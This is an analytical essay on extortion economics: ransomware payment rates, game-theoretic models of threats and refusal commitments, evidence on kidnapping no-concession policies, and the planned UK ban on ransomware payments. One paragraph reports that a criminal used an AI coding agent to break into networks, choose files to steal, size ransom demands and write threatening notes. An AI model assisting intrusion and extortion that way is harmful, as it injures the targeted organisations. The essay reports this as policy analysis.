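The MOVEit campaign had a very low payment rate but probably the most payers, and CL0P's real failures came later. Nobody seems to have paid after the Cleo campaign, possibly because the stolen files weren't very sensitive. But in 2025 the gang stole sensitive files from users of Oracle's business software, most of whom couldn't work out what had been taken. Coveware says this should have been ideal for extortion, yet it produced one of the weakest responses of any CL0P campaign. The potential damage was still high, so victims had probably changed their minds about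 what a payment would buy.

In February 2024, police forces from several countries took down LockBit, then a leading ransomware gang, and found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Many advisers had recommended paying LockBit because a gang that depends on ransoms has a strong incentive to keep its promises. The incentive was weaker than they thought because victims couldn't check whether LockBit had deleted their data.

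In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole millions of sales records belonging to customers of Klue, a software company. Someone reportedly paid a ransom to have the data deleted. But a separate criminal group turned out to have kept the victims' names and samples of the data, so the customers still faced extortion. Even if Icarus deleted its copy, the payment couldn't protect the customers from anyone else who already had copies.

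Suppose these cases lead the firm in the earlier example to raise its estimate of the chance of publication after payment from 50% to 80%. A gang's promise of silence is then worth $30,000 to the firm, down from $120,000. One gang's cheating therefore lowers the price that all the others can charge. In the leaked chats, a law firm that had authorised $1 million asked the Silent Ransom Group for proof that it would destroy every copy, and cited LockBit. The leak of these chats then exposed several victims that had paid to keep their attacks secret.

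Paying also doesn't remove a victim's legal duty to report the theft, and Coveware says it does little to prevent lawsuits. The victim faces the costs of reporting and lawsuits whether or not it pays, so they shouldn't affect how much it's willing to pay.

Some targets still pay large sums. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the money allegedly came from 27 law firms in six months, an average of about $7.7 million each. The figures come from the gang's own leaked records. Chainalysis could tie some of the cryptocurrency addresses to known extortions but couldn't confirm the total. Law firms depend on keeping their clients' secrets, so they may pay a lot to make a leak even slightly less likely. *US government body paid $1M in data-theft extortion* (Popa, 2026) describes a payment to another group, also without encryption.

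### What victims lose besides the ransom

When Bob pays Alice, nothing is destroyed. Ransomware is much more wasteful. Recovering from an attack cost the organisations in the Sophos survey an average of $1.70 million in spending and losses, excluding any ransom. About 27% of them paid, and the sizes of the payments imply an average of at least $1.27 million per payer, or about $340,000 averaged across all victims. The attacks therefore caused up to $5 of other losses for each dollar that reached an attacker. If the average payment was $2.5 million, those losses were about $2.50 per dollar. Neither ratio includes what firms spend on defence, or what attackers spend on attacks that fail.

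Ransomware has so far shifted little influence globally. The $820 million that Chainalysis counted is less than a thousandth of one percent of the world's yearly output, and attackers spend some of it on the next attack. Gangs that only steal data waste less because their victims can keep working, so they come closer to extortion that shifts resources without destroying them. However, they also have the hardest time convincing victims that they will keep their promise.

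### Does AI make extortion cheaper?

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The model helped break into networks and choose which files to take. It used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote threatening notes. Some demands were above $500,000.

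More recent reports mostly cover how attackers break in. The *Cyber Extortion Review* argues that AI is speeding up the discovery of software flaws, which leaves organisations less time to respond. Among ransomware cases where Beazley Security could identify the way in, the share that began with an attack on an exposed service rose from 14% to 28% in the third quarter of 2026, according to its *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026). The Sophos survey, which covers an earlier period, found that the share of attacks starting with a software flaw had fallen from 32% to 18%. Sophos gives AI part of the credit because defenders also use it to find flaws. None of these figures shows how many attackers used AI.

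AI mainly reduces c. If an attack costs a tenth as much to prepare, it can be profitable against victims who are a tenth as likely to pay. AI could also raise m by reading a victim's accounts and estimating its limit, and it could find the documents whose publication would hurt most. It probably has little effect on k, which was already close to zero for someone who only has to withhold a key or post some files. But AI can't prove that a criminal has deleted every copy of a file. If cheaper attacks bring in more small gangs with no reputation to protect, victims will have even less reason to pay for silence.

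## When does a commitment to refuse protect those who make it?

A firm whose files are already locked compares the ransom with the damage it faces that day, and paying often looks cheaper. A refusal commitment binds the target, before any threat arrives, not to give in. It doesn't reduce the damage from a threat that someone carries out, so it protects the target only if it deters people from making threats. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used game theory to ask when a government would want to bind itself this way against terrorists.

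### Who commits first

Suppose Alice decides in advance whether to threaten Bob, and wires her button to go off if Bob refuses. Bob decides in advance whether he would give in.

| | Bob would pay | Bob would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 |
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 each | $10,000 each |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither person could do better by changing only their own choice. In one, Alice threatens and Bob pays. In the other, Bob would refuse and Alice leaves him alone. Bob pays if he sees that Alice has committed before he chooses, while Alice makes no threat if she sees that Bob has committed first. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, Alice may lose $500 and Bob may lose everything.

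Bob's commitment to refuse helps him only by changing what Alice does. For any fixed choice by Alice, he does at least as well if he would pay as if he would refuse. So if she might threaten him regardless, he has to weigh that chance against the threats his commitment prevents.

### How rare does payment have to be?

Alice usually can't be sure what Bob would do. If he pays with probability q, and she always carries out a refused threat, her expected gain from threatening is

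qm − (1 − q)k − c.

This is zero when

q = (c + k)/(m + k).

With k at $500, c at zero and a demand of $1,000, the break-even payment rate is one third. If Alice faces many Bobs and can't tell them apart, more than two thirds of them have to refuse before she can expect to lose money by threatening any of them.

For a cheap cyberattack the threshold is much lower. If an attack costs $5,000 to prepare and almost nothing to follow through on, and the ransom is $150,000, the attacker breaks even when about 3% of victims pay. Galinkin, using a cost of $4,200, similarly finds that payment rates among victims whose data the attackers had encrypted would have to fall to between 2.5% and 4.6%. Coveware's latest rate of a little over 20% is several times higher.

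Larger ransoms lower the break-even rate further. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) report that the average ransomware payment grew by almost 20,000%, or about 200-fold. If the cost of an attack had stayed the same, the break-even rate would have fallen by a factor of 200. Galinkin expects attackers to quit before their profits reach zero, because they risk arrest and could earn a living some other way. He points out that halving the payment rate would cut the profit from one attack to roughly what a software engineer in Europe might earn, but a gang can carry out many attacks.

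Alice can also lower the threshold by committing to only a chance of pressing the button after each refusal. An 11% chance is just enough to make a $1,000 demand worth paying. It cuts her expected cost per refusal from $500 to $55, so she breaks even if about 5% of targets pay.

### What refusing costs the target

Suppose Bob would receive f threats a year if people knew he paid, and g threats a year if they knew he refused. Paying costs him fm a year. Refusing costs him gpD, where p is the chance that a refused threat is executed. Refusing is therefore cheaper if

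g/f < m/(pD).

If Alice carries out every threat Bob refuses, the right-hand side is $1,000/$10,000, so Bob's policy has to cut the number of threats by more than 90%.

| Demand | Chance of execution after a refusal | Fall in threats needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100% | More than 90% |
| $1,000 | 50% | More than 80% |
| $1,000 | 20% | More than 50% |
| $1,000 | Below 10% | None |
| $4,750 | 100% | More than 52.5% |
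| $4,750 | 50% | More than 5% |

Bob's critical risk for a $1,000 demand is 10%. If the threat is less likely than that to be carried out, he should refuse even if nobody ever learns that he did. If it is more likely, he expects to lose more by refusing than by complying, so he needs refusal to deter future demands. That deterrence is worth more when the demands are large. A policy of refusal is hardest to keep when the demand is modest and the punishment is certain and severe.

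Because giving in attracts other threateners, f may be large. Baumann considers a "threat auction", in which several extortionists outbid each other with ever worse threats against the same person. He tentatively expects such auctions to work badly, because nobody can satisfy all the extortionists, which makes a policy of never giving in more attractive.

### Getting the threatener to take notice

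Bob's commitment protects him only if Alice learns about it before she sets her timer. Ransomware gangs that attack whatever they can get into don't look up each victim's policy first. By the time they learn that a firm refuses to pay, they have already spent c, and asking for a ransom takes almost no further effort. A firm's own announcement that it won't pay is therefore unlikely to stop such a break-in, although it might influence a gang that picks its victims carefully.

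Alice also has to believe that Bob will refuse, which is harder to achieve than getting Bob to believe her threat. If she makes a threat she is certain to carry out anyway, Bob can save $9,000 by breaking his word and paying, while Alice can save only $500 by breaking hers. A forfeit of $600 was enough to hold Alice to her threat, but Bob would need to put up more than $9,000. Baumann suggests that a target can publicly announce that it will never give in, as the United States does with ransom demands from terrorists, so that paying would damage its credibility. Measures like this make the commitment more believable because they leave the target worse off if it ends up having to pay.

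Even a commitment that everyone knows about and believes can fail if the threatener doesn't respond to incentives. If more than 10% of the threats Bob faces come from people who would threaten him whatever his policy, he can't get the 90% fall he needs. Anger is a related problem. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) applies Reinhard Selten's model of kidnapping to ransomware. In the model, the chance that the files are lost without any exchange rises the further the victim's counter-offer falls short of the demand, and offering half the ransom halves the risk compared with offering nothing. An outright refusal could therefore reduce the number of threats while raising p for each one that still arrives. If p rose from 20% to 50%, Bob would need threats to fall by 80% instead of 50%.

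### Telling threats from hard bargaining

Bob also needs to know which demands to refuse. A commenter on Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* gives the example of a bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. The bank would do this in its own interest, so it is giving a warning in Schelling's sense. An owner who refused to pay on principle would lose the house.

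Mistaking ordinary business proposals for threats can easily cost more than the threats do. Suppose Bob gets 20 proposals a year, each worth $2,000 to him, and 5% of them look like threats. Strictly refusing threats would then cost him $2,000 a year in good deals. If he would otherwise have paid two $1,000 demands a year, the policy only breaks even, and only if it stops every threat. If he relaxes the policy, Alice can disguise her demands as business proposals.

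*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies a closely related problem. A claimant takes some share of a pie, and can take so much that the responder would rather fight. The responder sees only a noisy signal of how much was taken, then accepts or contests the claim. If he contests it, both get nothing. For example, a government might have to respond to construction on a disputed island without knowing whether the buildings are civilian or military.

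In every equilibrium in which the responder sometimes accepts, the claimant takes exactly the whole pie, so he does equally badly whether he accepts or fights. In the best such equilibrium, he accepts if the signal is below a cut-off and fights if it is above. He has to fight sometimes, because if he always accepted, the claimant would take even more. They would both prefer that she take a little less and that he always accept, but he can't see whether she has taken less, and she can't credibly tell him. If the errors in the signal follow a bell curve, Wolitzky's formula gives a 95% chance of agreement when their standard deviation is a tenth of the pie, 70% when it is half the pie, and 38% when it is the whole pie.

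When the two sides play repeatedly, whether the responder can deter large claims depends on who sees the signal. If both see it, he can hold the claimant to a smaller share by fighting whenever the signal crosses a known line. If he lets one crossing pass, both know it, and the arrangement may collapse into permanent conflict, so he has a reason to fight even when accepting would be better in the short run. If only he sees the signal, he no longer has this reason. A responder who is getting a decent share would then rather accept than fight, whatever he has seen, so the claimant can claim everything. Wolitzky proves this for strategies based on public information and the responder's current signal, and leaves open whether more complicated strategies could do better.

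Wolitzky concludes that anyone who wants to deter aggressive claims can benefit from committing to publish what they know. Firms often hide that they have been hacked, partly to avoid the question of how to respond, and this makes deterrence harder. For the same reason, Bob should say publicly what he counts as a threat and report the threats he receives. But he should be careful about responses he can't take back. In a version of the model where contesting a claim starts a permanent conflict, the chance that the two sides are still at peace falls towards zero over time.

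### Each refusal mostly protects other people

When a firm pays a ransom, it makes attacks more attractive, and most of the later victims will be other firms. Suppose one payment leads to $200,000 of extra losses, spread evenly over 1,000 similar firms, and that refusing would cost the victim $40,000 more than paying. Refusing would save the firms $160,000 as a group, but the victim would spend $40,000 to avoid only $200 of its own future losses, so it pays.

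Dey and Lahiri (2021), in *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?*, analyze this for two firms over an unlimited number of periods. Each firm either always pays or always refuses. Both face the same chance of a breach, which depends on how many of them paid in the previous period. Suppose that chance is 10% if neither paid, 30% if one did and 50% if both did. Suppose also that firms give costs 10% less weight for each period of delay. If the ransom is $100,000 and refusing costs $140,000, each firm expects the following total costs.

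| | The other firm refuses | The other firm pays |
|---|---|---|
| This firm refuses | $126,000 | $154,000 |
| This firm pays | $110,000 | $141,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, paying is cheaper for each firm whatever the other does, so both pay, and each loses $15,000 more than if both had refused. Dey and Lahiri assume that the firms can see each other's breaches but not each other's payments, so neither can punish the other for paying.

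The result depends on how much more refusing costs than paying. With these breach rates and a ransom of $100,000, both firms refuse without outside pressure if refusing costs less than about $122,000. Between $122,000 and $128,000, one refuses and the other pays and benefits from the first firm's refusal. Above $128,000, both pay, even though they would be better off together refusing until the cost reaches about $156,000. Beyond that, a ban on payments would leave them worse off. A hospital that could lose ten times the ransom by refusing is well past that point, at least if nothing else changes. The model assumes that some risk of a breach always remains, so it leaves out the possibility that a ban makes attackers give up altogether.

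How much a refusal benefits others also depends on the type of attack. *The Uneasy Case for a Ransom Tax* (Nieuwesteeg and Faure, 2023) contrasts the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, with the 2021 attack on the software firm Kaseya, which spread to its customers and to their customers. An attacker earns nothing from a costly attack if its only target refuses, but loses little when one of many victims does. Refusal commitments are therefore least rewarding against cheap, scattered attacks, which also have the lowest break-even payment rate.

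An insurer can consider some of the benefit that a single firm ignores. In the example with 1,000 firms, an insurer that covered 100 of them would avoid $20,000 of future losses by refusing, but refusing would cost $40,000. It would need to cover more than 200 firms before refusing saved it money. Nieuwesteeg and Faure point out that insurers' pools are often too small, and that uninsured firms would benefit from the insurers' refusals without paying for them.

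Governments could instead tax ransom payments or help firms that refuse to pay. In Dey and Lahiri's later *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks*, which models many firms, these measures can work if attackers don't adapt. But attackers may respond in ways that make victims more willing to pay, and a ban on payments may then be the only remedy.

Free-riding can also make people refuse. Baumann imagines that Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people, instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. Each of them would like the others to pay, and anyone who pays may lose the rest of their money anyway because someone else refused. This makes paying less attractive, so a group might be harder to extort than one person with the same wealth. But if Alice can threaten them one at a time, and they don't band together to punish her, Baumann thinks being separate probably makes them more vulnerable.

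### Giving in some of the time

Bob could refuse just often enough to make threats unprofitable, and pay the rest of the time. Samin takes this idea from *planecrash*, a work of online fiction by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It starts from the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the second person thinks $5 each is fair but is offered $4. If she accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the proposer, who would keep $6, expects slightly less than the $5 he would have got from an even split, yet she still gets her $4 most of the time. By the same reasoning, she accepts an offer of $1 with a probability just under 5/9.

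Samin applies the same rule to the game of Chicken. In his example, a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other driver gives in and −100 if they crash. A fair arrangement would give him 2. The other driver can give in 97% of the time and still leave him with less than 2 on average.

Bob's highest safe probability of paying is slightly less than one third, the break-even rate from earlier. At that rate, Alice expects to lose money by demanding $1,000. If she threatens him anyway and always follows through when he refuses, he loses about $7,000 on average, instead of the $10,000 he would lose by always refusing.

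| Threat | Bob can pay with a probability just under |
|---|---|
| Alice demands $200 | 71% |
| Alice demands $1,000 | 33% |
| Alice demands $4,750 | 9.5% |
| Ransomware: $5,000 to prepare, $150,000 demanded | 3.3% |

The rule is most useful when carrying out the threat would be terrible for the threatener, as it is in Chicken. When carrying it out would do the threatener little harm, Bob has to refuse nearly all threats, so randomising helps him very little.

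He also needs to know Alice's costs. If he thinks pressing the button costs her $500 but it really costs $100, paying a third of the time gives her an average profit of $267 per threat. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to refuse outright. A target with partial information should pay only at a rate it is sure is safe.

Several commenters on Samin's post ask what happens if the threatener can try again. Suppose Bob refuses to pay $1,000, and Alice, before pressing the button, asks for $200 instead. If he applies the rule separately to each demand, she breaks even on the second one, so she loses nothing by having the first refused and gains about $333 on average. Bob could ignore everything she says after his first refusal, but he would miss offers that improved for honest reasons, such as new information about what a deal is worth. Samin suggests refusing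 and making counter-offers until the other side reaches its final position, and only then randomising. One commenter replies that it may be impossible to tell whether a better offer reflects new information or a bargaining tactic.

Another objection is that the rule rewards people for disguising their threats. Anyone would get out of the way of a boulder rolling down a hill, so an extortionist has an incentive to look like one, for example by sending a representative who has no authority to negotiate. Samin answers that the target should get out of the way of natural boulders but not of ones that somebody sent because they expected people to move. This distinction is right in principle, but to apply it Bob has to work out where the boulder came from, and his evidence may be as noisy as the responder's in Wolitzky's model.

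Showing others that one randomises is also difficult in practice. A government that visibly rolled dice over hostages' lives would face outrage. Commenters suggest being unpredictable without literal dice, or publishing a record of past decisions. A record would take many threats to build up, and someone who saw only a few payments might conclude that the target usually pays.

The most serious objection also applies to full refusal. Both policies deter Alice only if she bases her choice on Bob's policy. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, asks why Bob should be confident that she will. Bob has made his own policy independent of hers so that she can't exploit him, and she can reason in the same way. If she thinks that half of all targets give in to unconditional threats, which is above her break-even rate of one third, she commits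 to threatening without checking what Bob has done. Bob thinks that fewer than 10% of threateners are like that, so he commits to refusing. Bob then loses everything, even though both chose sensibly given their beliefs.

Some decision theorists hope that sufficiently rational agents would avoid this by being "updateless", that is, by following the policy they would have chosen before learning anything about their situation. An updateless Bob would need no forfeit to keep him from paying. In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky stresses that such an agent has no reason to avoid information, since it can respond to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. The post's author agrees, but replies that the agent's earlier self still had to decide how far its actions should depend on what others do. Agents with different starting beliefs will decide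 this differently, and their policies may clash. Being cleverer doesn't obviously help, because the other side is cleverer too, just as getting better at Go doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of yourself.

DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because a wider range of opponents will accept fair demands than greedy ones. A commenter on Samin's post adds that targets might cooperate with each other, which could strengthen the case for refusal, though other factors could weaken it. If deterrence fails, giving in some of the time at least limits the damage. Samin's drivers would crash in 3% of such encounters instead of all of them. But Bob, whose threatener risks only $500, would still be ruined about two thirds of the time.

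## Have policies of refusing to pay reduced extortion?

In March 1973, the terrorist group Black September took two American diplomats and several other people hostage in Khartoum, Sudan. Its demands included the release of the man who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked about this, President Nixon said that the US government would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the news and within hours murdered the two Americans and a Belgian official. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) recounts that Nixon's answer to the reporter became general policy. The State Department had originally wanted mainly to make the countries where kidnappings happened deal with the kidnappers themselves, rather than to deter kidnappings.

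Britain also refuses to pay ransoms to kidnappers, while several governments in continental Europe reportedly pay them. This difference makes kidnapping the best source of long-run evidence on commitments to refuse payment.

### Why a pledge can fail

Lapan and Sandler argued that a pledge not to make concessions works only if kidnappers fully believe it and no hostage is so valuable that the government would rather break the pledge.

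Suppose a kidnapping costs $200,000 to carry out, the ransom is $4 million, and the kidnappers lose nothing by killing a hostage. They break even if 5% of their demands succeed. Suppose also that the government has pledged not to pay, and values the credibility it would lose by breaking that pledge at $10 million. It will then refuse to pay for a hostage whose death it counts as an $8 million loss, but it will pay for one whose death it counts as a $50 million loss. If one hostage in ten is that valuable to the government, kidnapping is profitable even though the government refuses nine times out of ten. Kidnapping would look just as profitable if the government would never pay but kidnappers thought there was a 10% chance that it would.

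Kidnappers may also gain when the government refuses. If the publicity is worth $300,000 to them, they still benefit overall even if nobody ever pays. Jenkins thinks this kind of indifference to payment is the most important reason the American policy might not deter kidnappers. Some groups make demands they expect a government to reject, so they can blame it for the hostage's death.

The United States has also given kidnappers reasons to doubt that it will refuse concessions. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, expecting Iran to get American hostages in Lebanon released. Some hostages came home, but the kidnappers took new ones, which gave them more people to trade. Many kidnappers don't need the government to pay, because families and employers can. The US government discourages these payments but does not prosecute them. Of the 356 kidnappings of Americans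 that Jenkins counts between 1970 and 2016, unknown perpetrators carried out 118, and most of these seem to have been criminals after cash.

### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) found that policies of refusing to pay reduce extortion. But New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens are taken hostage.

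| Source | Data | Method | Finding on the number of kidnappings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt and colleagues | Kidnappings in 1978–2013, for three groups of countries that conceded at different rates | Statistical model of changes in the monthly rate | Kidnappers' successes led to 64–87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, and 26–57% more in 1978–2013 |
| New America | 1,185 Western hostages of terrorists, militants and pirates, 2001–2016 | Comparison of numbers and outcomes by nationality | No clear link with ransom policy |
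| Jenkins | 356 kidnappings of Americans in 1970–2016, case studies and later research | Historical review | Little evidence that refusing deters, somewhat better evidence that paying encourages |

Brandt and colleagues model kidnappings as random events whose average rate can jump at unknown dates. They estimate when the jumps happened and how the rate changed after kidnappers' earlier successes. A growing terrorist group may both win more concessions and kidnap more people, so a rise in the rate after concessions doesn't prove that the concessions caused it. Jenkins adds that many of the kidnappings after 2001 took place in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans.

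The countries in this study also behaved more alike than their reputations suggest. Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans and 10.4% of those involving Britons. For the ten countries whose governments reportedly pay, the figure was 23.8%. In the example above, where kidnappers break even at 5%, kidnapping would be worthwhile at all of these rates.

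New America's comparison has a different weakness. It counts 225 American hostages, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons, but doesn't adjust for how many citizens of each country were within kidnappers' reach. If Americans in dangerous places outnumbered the French there by more than about 1.6 to one, an American there was less likely to be kidnapped than a French citizen. Jenkins's totals, also unadjusted, show no lasting fall after 1973, with 78 kidnappings of Americans in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the policy.

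Concessions could encourage kidnapping even though citizens of countries that refuse to pay are no safer, if kidnappers can't choose their victims' nationality. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, in a 2015 West Point study that Jenkins summarises, conclude that jihadist groups often kidnap whoever happens to be within reach. A ransom for a German hostage would then encourage kidnappings of Westerners in general, and an American refusal would protect Germans about as much as Americans. A country that refuses alone would therefore bear most of the harm and get little of the benefit, like a firm that refuses to pay a ransomware gang.

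### What refusal costs the hostages

The evidence on what happens to hostages is much clearer. New America found that jihadist groups had freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union (excluding Britain), compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. In Syria, the Islamic State held 16 continental Europeans and released 14. It also held four Americans, murdering three, and the fourth died in captivity.

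Policy probably explains only part of this difference, because jihadist groups had other reasons to kill Americans. But France has a similar reputation among these groups, and they have released French hostages much more often. New America reports that 12 of the 16 French deaths in its data came after France began taking a harder line in 2010, with fewer ransoms and more rescue attempts. This change was more than a refusal to pay, and failed rescues and reprisals for them caused several of the deaths.

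Whether refusing to pay saves lives depends on how many kidnappings it prevents. Suppose a country that refuses suffers 100 kidnappings and would otherwise have suffered 187, in line with the highest estimate by Brandt and colleagues. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Westerners. If policy caused the whole difference, refusing would lead to 47 deaths instead of 22. In this example, refusing would save lives only if fewer than about 22% of the refusing country's hostages were killed.

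This calculation makes refusal look worse than it is, because some of the gap comes from hostility to the United States and because it leaves out the people terrorists kill using ransom money. But it shows that a policy can prevent nearly half of all kidnappings and still lead to more hostage deaths.

### When someone else can pay

In the early 1970s, Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina responded differently to urban guerrillas. Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, who was kidnapped that December. Uruguay refused to release prisoners, but kidnappings continued there too, often for publicity. By the middle of the decade, kidnappings had declined in all three countries.

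Jenkins attributes this decline mainly to the suppression of the groups, which included torture in Brazil and a brutal campaign against all opposition in Argentina. Lawful policing can have a similar effect. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, but kidnapping is rare there because kidnappers are likely to go to prison. Reliable arrests make every kidnapping riskier, whether or not anyone would pay, so their effect doesn't depend on kidnappers believing a pledge not to pay.

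Argentina's government refused to make concessions, but companies were willing to pay, so the guerrillas switched from kidnapping officials to kidnapping executives. Their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. When foreign companies withdrew their expatriate staff, the guerrillas kidnapped local employees instead. A single kidnapping could bring in more than $1 million, while Uruguay's guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise that much. Refusal may have protected Argentine officials, but the guerrillas probably ended up richer than if they had kept targeting officials.

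### Italy's frozen assets

To stop families from paying ransoms, an Italian law of March 1991 required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnapping victim's family and restricted ransom insurance. In principle, even a family desperate to get a hostage back can't pay if it can't get at its money. But families can still borrow from friends or hide assets, and Jenkins warns that outlawing payments may just lead families to negotiate in secret.

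Kidnappings in Italy almost disappeared, but most of the decline came before the law. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021), a study of the Calabrian mafia, counts 511 kidnappings across Italy between 1974 and 1984, about 46 a year, and 102 between 1985 and 1994, about ten a year. The yearly rate fell by 78%, and the second period was already more than half over when the law passed.

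Barbieri and Mete treat the freeze as only part of the explanation. The drug trade had become a safer and more profitable business for the mafia, and they give more weight to police behaviour and growing political pressure to protect victims' lives. The timing doesn't prove that freezing assets was useless, because the authorities could already do it at their discretion before 1991. The law might also have helped keep kidnapping from coming back. Jenkins, however, sees little apparent effect from ransom bans in Italy or Colombia.

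*Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) examines how the law affected the kidnappings that still happened. In its model, a kidnapper keeps waiting as long as the family's offer is rising fast enough to justify the cost and danger of holding the hostage. A freeze gives him a reason to settle sooner if it stops the offer from rising, but to hold out if it reduces the opening offer.

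They tested this on 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010, which lasted just under two months on average. Kidnappings after the law were significantly shorter. But the data leave out the 28 victims who died, so they can't show whether the law made kidnappers more likely to kill. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon, in *Ransom Kidnapping*, write that limiting a family's ability to pay reduces the number of kidnappings, but warn that it may also affect how many victims die and how long they are held.

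### Bans on ransomware payments

In 2021, North Carolina barred state agencies and local governments from paying ransomware attackers or communicating with them. Florida banned payments by its state agencies, counties and cities in 2022. It is hard to tell whether either law has reduced attacks. Attackers who break into any vulnerable network they find may not know which state the network is in, and the number of attacks on one state's towns could easily change by chance.

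In 2023, members of the International Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group of several dozen governments, also declared that institutions under their national governments' authority should not pay ransoms. A government that breaks this pledge faces no penalty except embarrassment. The pledge also doesn't cover private companies, so it doesn't apply to most of the attackers' potential victims.

On 3 December 2026, the British government confirmed that it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies, such as schools, councils and hospitals, and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), the ban aims to make these organisations less attractive targets. Citing the BBC, Zorz reports in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical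 infrastructure orgs* (2026) that the ban will also cover extortion based only on stolen data, and that organisations that break it will be fined. There are no results yet because the government still has to put the ban into law, which it intends to do through its National Security Bill.

Private firms outside critical infrastructure will still be free to pay, unless a payment would break sanctions. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, notes that the announcement omitted an earlier plan to make these firms notify officials before paying, which would have let the government block payments to sanctioned criminals. Medium and large organisations will instead have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days. They will have to disclose any payment only after making it, which should help the police trace the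 money but is too late to stop the payment.

### What if attackers can't tell who is barred?

The government will tell infrastructure operators that the ban covers them, but for security reasons it won't publish a definitive list of them. A spokesperson did not respond when Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is barred from paying.

Suppose 20% of British victims would pay without a ban, and a ban covers 10% of victims. If attackers can't tell the victims apart and every covered organisation obeys, the chance that an attack earns a ransom falls from 20% to 18%. A cheap attack that breaks even when about 3% of victims pay would remain profitable until the ban covered 85% of victims. But if attackers could recognise covered organisations before spending anything, they would have no financial reason to attack them.

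The secrecy matters less for schools and hospitals, since anyone can recognise them, but many attackers don't check who they are attacking. In early 2025, the think tank RUSI held a workshop with 38 participants, mostly senior people from infrastructure companies, insurers, law firms and firms that respond to attacks, along with officials. Zorz reports that some of them doubted that a ban would greatly reduce attacks, because most attackers are opportunistic and don't specifically target Britain.

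Even opportunistic attackers have to make some choices after a break-in. For example, a gang that knew a hospital couldn't pay would have less reason to buy access to its network from the criminals who had broken in, and those criminals would then earn less from breaking into hospitals. This effect would take time, and it would do little to deter a gang that can lock a hospital's files at almost no extra cost.

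Publishing a list of the organisations it covers would make the ban a better deterrent, but might also help saboteurs find important targets. The government could instead let operators decide whether to announce that they are covered. If most of them did, the ones that kept quiet would look more likely to pay. Without a published list, private firms that are free to pay could also claim to be barred, and if enough of them did this, attackers would stop believing the organisations that really are barred.

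### Would the covered organisations obey?

The ban applies to some of the victims who would find it hardest to refuse, such as hospitals locked out of their patient records. To deter a hospital from paying, the fine has to cost it more on average than paying would save. Suppose a £1 million ransom would spare a hospital £5 million in losses, a net saving of £4 million. If the authorities would detect 80% of illegal payments, the fine would have to be above £5 million. A fine on a public hospital also takes money from the service that the ban is supposed to protect, so attackers might reasonably wonder whether the government would impose it.

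The government could make refusing to pay less harmful by helping victims recover. The Cabinet Office says £90 million will support small and medium-sized businesses, but the ban doesn't apply to most of them. Better backups and emergency staff at hospitals would reduce the harm from an attack and make a hospital's refusal to pay more believable.

Even if the ban fails to deter attackers, it will reduce what they earn, though probably not by much. RUSI's participants thought British organisations were probably only a single-digit percentage of ransomware victims worldwide. If the figure is 5%, and the ban covers a tenth of those British victims, it affects one victim in 200. Gangs could make up for that loss with a few more attacks elsewhere.

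Private firms in Britain are an obvious alternative target, as companies were for Argentina's guerrillas. A gang that now attacks councils might switch to the councils' private suppliers, which can still pay. The ban could then protect public services without reducing extortion overall.

### How to tell whether the ban works

A fall in reported payments by covered organisations would show only that they were obeying the law or hiding their payments. To find out whether the ban deters attackers, researchers would have to compare the change in attacks on covered organisations after it takes effect with the change in attacks on private firms in Britain and on similar public bodies in countries without a ban.

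| What the ban does | Attacks on covered organisations | Attacks on private firms in Britain | Attacks on similar organisations abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents attacks | Fall | Don't rise | Don't rise |
| Moves them within Britain | Fall | Rise | Don't rise |
| Moves them abroad | Fall | Don't rise | Rise |
| Has no effect on attackers | Follow the general trend | Follow the general trend | Follow the general trend |

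Compulsory reporting will complicate this comparison. The government believes many serious attacks now go unreported, so the recorded number will probably jump once reporting is compulsory, even if the real number stays the same. Starting the reporting a year or more before the ban would help, as would making covered organisations report on the same terms as private firms. Researchers would also need a record of attacks that defenders stopped early, because better security can reduce the number of successful attacks without deterring anyone.

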